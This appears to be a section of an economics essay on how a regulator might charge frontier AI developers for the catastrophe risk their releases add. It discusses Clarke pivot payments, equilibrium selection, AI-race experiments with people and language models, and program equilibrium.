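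This explanation of where conjectures come from is clever, but it suits frontier AI badly. It relies on a large population of firms that meet many different opponents, and on unsuccessful firms copying successful ones or going bankrupt. There are only a few frontier developers. Selection also works through profit, and a catastrophe that hasn't happened yet doesn't reduce anybody's profit. In the example, selection would favour the beliefs that lead to 15.

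*An Experimental Test of the Consistent-Conjectures Hypothesis* (Holt, 1982) tested the idea on 24 students at the University of Minnesota. Pairs of students chose how much to produce, for real money, in a market where the consistent slope is −1, so each firm should expect its rival to replace every unit it gives up (a replacement rate of 1). The consistent-conjectures theory predicts a combined output of 24, Cournot's theory predicts 16, and perfect collusion would give 12. By the final period, the average combined output was between 14 and 16, and no pair produced more than 21.

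The students produced imaginary goods, not risk, so the result does not apply directly to AI companies. It is still a useful warning, because a regulator who trusted the theory would have concluded that replacement was complete and charged nothing.

### A planner who solves the problem again

A regulator can avoid forecasting what rivals will do by calculating what it would allow them to do. The method goes back to *Multipart Pricing of Public Goods* (Clarke, 1971), which concerns goods that everyone shares, such as a public park. People have a reason to understate how much they want the park if their answer raises their bill. Clarke therefore lets each person's answer affect how much of the good is provided, but bases that person's payment terms only on everyone else's answers.

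Economists now call the simplest version the Clarke pivot payment. A planner collects reports and picks the option that is best for the group as a whole. The planner then leaves out one participant and picks again. That participant pays the amount the others lose because it is present.

Of the two developers, A earns 12 by releasing and B earns 7. The first release does harm of 10, whichever developer makes it, and the second adds none. The planner's total is 9 (12 + 7 − 10) if both release, 2 if only A does, −3 if only B does and 0 if neither does, so the planner lets both release.

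To find A's payment, the planner solves the problem again without A. A release by B alone would do more harm than good, so nobody would release, and B and the public would have a total of 0. With A included, B gains 7 and the public loses 10, for a total of −3. A therefore pays 3. Leaving out B changes nothing for A and the public, so B pays nothing.

A has no reason to lie about what its release is worth. If it claimed 100, it would still pay 3. If it claimed only 2, the planner would stop both releases, and A would lose the 9 it could have kept.

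This breaks the circle because "without A" is now the result of applying a published rule to the reports of everyone except A, so it no longer depends on B's behaviour under the charge. With a limited list of options, there is always a highest total, and the rule can include a way to settle ties. The planner also avoids the bad equilibrium in the original release game, where each release earned only 4, because it compares the totals directly and allows neither release.

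This approach requires a much more powerful regulator, one that decides who may release a model, so it is a licensing system with payments attached. The regulator also needs to know how much harm a model would do. Sinn (1993), in *Pigou and Clarke join hands*, applies Clarke's method to a polluted river, where the downstream waterworks can report what dirty water costs them. The potential victims of an AI catastrophe include everyone alive, and few of them could quantify a model's danger.

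Sinn uses the Clarke payment only for the waterworks. The polluters pay an ordinary tax on whatever they discharge above a level that the authority fixes in advance, and receive money if they stay below it. They report their costs honestly if there are too many of them for any one to shift the tax rate. If there are only a few, they may misreport, so Sinn advises setting the level as close as possible to the right answer. A polluter near that level pays or receives very little, so it gains little by distorting the rate. Frontier AI has few developers, so under Sinn's version the regulator would again rely mostly on a baseline fixed in advance.

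Collusion is another weakness, and Clarke begins by assuming that participants can't make side deals. Suppose both developers claim 10 in the release game where each release earns 4. The planner's total for both releasing is then 10 + 10 − 10 = 10, so it allows both. When the planner leaves A out of the calculation, B's claimed 10 cancels the harm, so A appears to leave the others no worse off. The same holds for B, so neither developer pays anything, and the public suffers the harm of 10.

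Even with honest reports, the outcome the planner would choose without A can differ from what would have happened. Without A, reckless rivals might have released models that no planner would approve. A then pays for making the world worse than a well-run one. That charge may be reasonable, but it doesn't measure the difference A made. The discrepancy grows when developers share a risk budget. If the planner would give A's whole allowance to B and C, the replacement rate is 1 by design, and A's payment reflects the profit B and C missed rather than any danger to the public.

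### When the model gives several answers

A regulator who sticks with forecasting may find that the model has several equilibria, and then has to choose one. *Equilibrium selection in a nonlinear duopoly game with adaptive expectations* (Bischi and Kopel, 2001) gives an example with two firms that keep revising what they expect of each other. Several sets of beliefs are both stable and consistent, and which one the firms reach depends on their initial beliefs.

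Suppose A releases a dangerous model, and that in A's absence B and C would play the release game in which each release earns 4. That game has two stable equilibria. A's charge is zero in the one where both release and 10 in the one where neither does.

| How the regulator chooses | What it assumes about B and C | A's charge | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| By history | They go on doing what they do now | 0 if they release now, 10 if they hold back | Developers in an industry that is already reckless |
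| By risk dominance | They hold back | 10 | The public, until releases become more profitable |
| By the most dangerous outcome | They release | 0 | A |
| By the safest outcome | They hold back | 10 | The public, though A may pay for harm it didn't add |
| By reporting a range | Either | Between 0 and 10 | Whoever decides what to do with the range |

A baseline based on rivals' past behavior is the easiest to check, but it means A owes less if B and C have behaved badly. If every company in the industry releases, none of them would owe anything. The first company to release in a careful industry would owe the full amount. That effect is useful, but it depends on the industry having been careful to begin with.

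Risk dominance favours the equilibrium that requires less confidence in the other player. In a symmetrical game like this one, each player makes the choice that would be best if the other were equally likely to release or hold back. At those odds, B expects to earn 4 from releasing and to pay 5 on average, so it holds back. If a release earned 6, B would release. B's choice changes at 5, where A's charge drops from 10 to zero. A would therefore have an incentive to argue that its rivals' products were slightly more lucrative than they appeared.

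The more dangerous the world would have been without A, the less harm A appears to add. A regulator who wants to err on the side of safety therefore has to assume that A's rivals would have behaved well, but this risks overcharging. If A, B and C all release and the regulator makes that assumption about each of them in turn, they owe 30 in total for harm of 10.

A range is the most honest of these answers and would do for a published risk report, but it can't serve as a bill because somebody would still have to pick a number. Developers would quote the bottom of the range and their critics the top. Charging the midpoint, 5, would happen to work here because it is more than the 4 that A earns, but there is no principled reason to choose the midpoint.

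### What experiments show about responses

Better evidence about how competitors respond would narrow these choices. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people play rival technology companies online. In each round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The leader won a prize but could lose everything. The chance of that loss rose with the share of rounds the leader had played unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

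The data did not support the main predictions, which the researchers had registered in advance. People played unsafe about equally often whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%, and their general appetite for risk did not predict their choices. In an exploratory analysis of 2,888 choices by 338 participants, people were more likely to play unsafe after their rival had just done so.

The coefficient for this effect is 0.640, which multiplies the odds of playing unsafe by about 1.9 for someone who had just played safe and was roughly level with the rival. If that person's chance of playing unsafe would otherwise have been 50%, it rises to about 65%.

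There are good reasons not to rely on that figure. In the researchers' preregistered statistical model, which allows each pair its own general tendency, the coefficient is only 0.282 and just misses the usual standard of significance. With that coefficient, the same 50% would rise to 57%. Part of the larger effect may come from habits that a pair developed together over the race, rather than from a reaction to the last move. Fernández Domingos and Han themselves describe associations, not causes. The evidence for the claim in their title is weaker still, because the link between falling behind and playing unsafe is significant in only some versions of the analysis.

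If the pattern is real, rivals move in the same direction, which is the opposite of replacement. The industry would then belong in the top row of the first table, where each developer owes more than its own 10 units. But the experiment measured only how people react to a competitor's last move. It could not show what they would do if the competitor left, because every participant always had exactly one rival.

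In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the same game in August. They trained a simple program to predict each group's next move from five facts, and measured how much it relied on each fact. The rival's last move carried 48% of the weight for humans, 51% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 4% for GPT-5-nano, which relied mainly on the gap between the two players. The human figure, though, comes from a predictor that did only modestly better than chance.

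Claude Opus 5's similar figure of 43% is an artefact, according to Pham and colleagues. The model played unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high. Its rival did the same, so the rival's last move only indicated which version of the game they were in. Real companies could create the same illusion. If two developers both loosen their safeguards when demand rises, each will seem to be copying the other.

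Instructions mattered even more than the choice of model. Describing a company's executive as risk-seeking instead of cautious raised unsafe play by 51 to 98 percentage points. It's also unclear how well some models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested one other model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and found that it recalled the rules 97% of the time but correctly worked out the next state of the race only 22% of the time. A regulator who simulated the industry with language models could get almost any response slope by changing the model or the prompt.

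Conditions in both studies also differed greatly from those at a real AI company. An unsafe choice could reduce the rival's earnings or deprive it of the prize, but only the player who made the choice risked losing everything, so nothing in the game resembles a catastrophe for outsiders. Players had no boards, regulators or reputations, and races lasted only about nine rounds. Better evidence would come from watching how rivals respond when one developer slows down for its own reasons, as OpenAI did in the summer of 2026. A few such episodes might show whether the slope is positive or negative, but they would not be enough to distinguish a replacement rate of 0.9 from one of 0.95, a difference that halves the bill.

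### Published response rules

Developers could publish how they would respond to rivals, so that the regulator would not have to guess. But one developer's rule can refer to a rival's rule, which can refer back to the first. If A's policy is to do whatever B does, and B's is to do whatever A does, a computer trying to work out A's conduct would first have to work out B's, which would require working out A's, and it would never finish.

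In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz found a way round this, called program equilibrium. Each player submits a computer program that can read the other player's program before it acts. Suppose that two developers each earn 3 if both are careful and 1 if both are careless, while a developer that is careless alone earns 5 and its careful rival earns nothing. Normally both would be careless. Now suppose that each submits a program that is careful if the other program is identical to it and careless otherwise.

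Each program compares two pieces of text and doesn't have to predict what the other program will do. The comparison is quick and always gives an answer. Because the texts match, both developers are careful. If B submitted any other text, A would be careless and B would earn at most 1, so B has no reason to change.

Adam Kalai, Ehud Kalai, Ehud Lehrer and Dov Samet generalised this in 2010. In their version, each player may choose a commitment from a list that specifies in advance what each commitment does against every other. A commitment responds to the rival's choice of commitment, not to the rival's conduct, so neither commitment has to wait for the other. Michael Peters and Balázs Szentes did something similar for contracts in 2012. They number every possible contract, using a technique from the logician Kurt Gödel, so that one contract can depend on another's number without anyone first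 working out what the other contract leads to.

These methods remove the regress but leave many equilibria. Kalai and his co-authors call their result a commitment folk theorem, after a family of results in which almost any outcome can be stable. They show that with two players, suitable commitments can support any possible outcome that gives each player at least what it could guarantee itself alone. In the example, each developer can guarantee itself 1, so two programs that are always careless are still an equilibrium. So is a deal in which B is always careful and A is careless a fifth of the time, which earns A 3.4 and B 2.4.

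The public does not submit a program in this game. In the release game under a counterfactual charge, commitments can support either outcome, and developers free to write their own rules would presumably choose to release, since only that outcome benefits them. Peters and Szentes also find that when players have private information, contracts of this kind can achieve less than a central planner could.

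Real safety policies are harder to compare than programs. Two companies may word the same policy differently, and an exact comparison would treat even a difference in punctuation as a refusal to cooperate. A program also runs as written, whereas a company can publish a policy and ignore it, so somebody would have to enforce the policies.

A major advantage of using published rules as baselines is that they can directly cover what developers would do if a rival were absent. If B and C each state that they would stay at 10 units if A withdrew, the replacement rate is zero and A is charged for 10 units. If each states that it would add 4.5 units, the rate is 0.9 and A is charged for 1. But B and C then control A's charge, and A helps to control theirs. All three could publish a rule promising to fill 90% of any gap. Their combined charge would fall from 30 units to 3 without any change in conduct,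 and nobody would find out whether the promises were sincere unless one of them withdrew.

A regulator could require the rules to be binding, but it could hardly force a company to take more risk because a competitor had left. The only promise it could sensibly enforce is not to fill the gap. If every rival has made that promise and the regulator can enforce it, the rules make the replacement rate zero, and each developer pays for its own 10 units.
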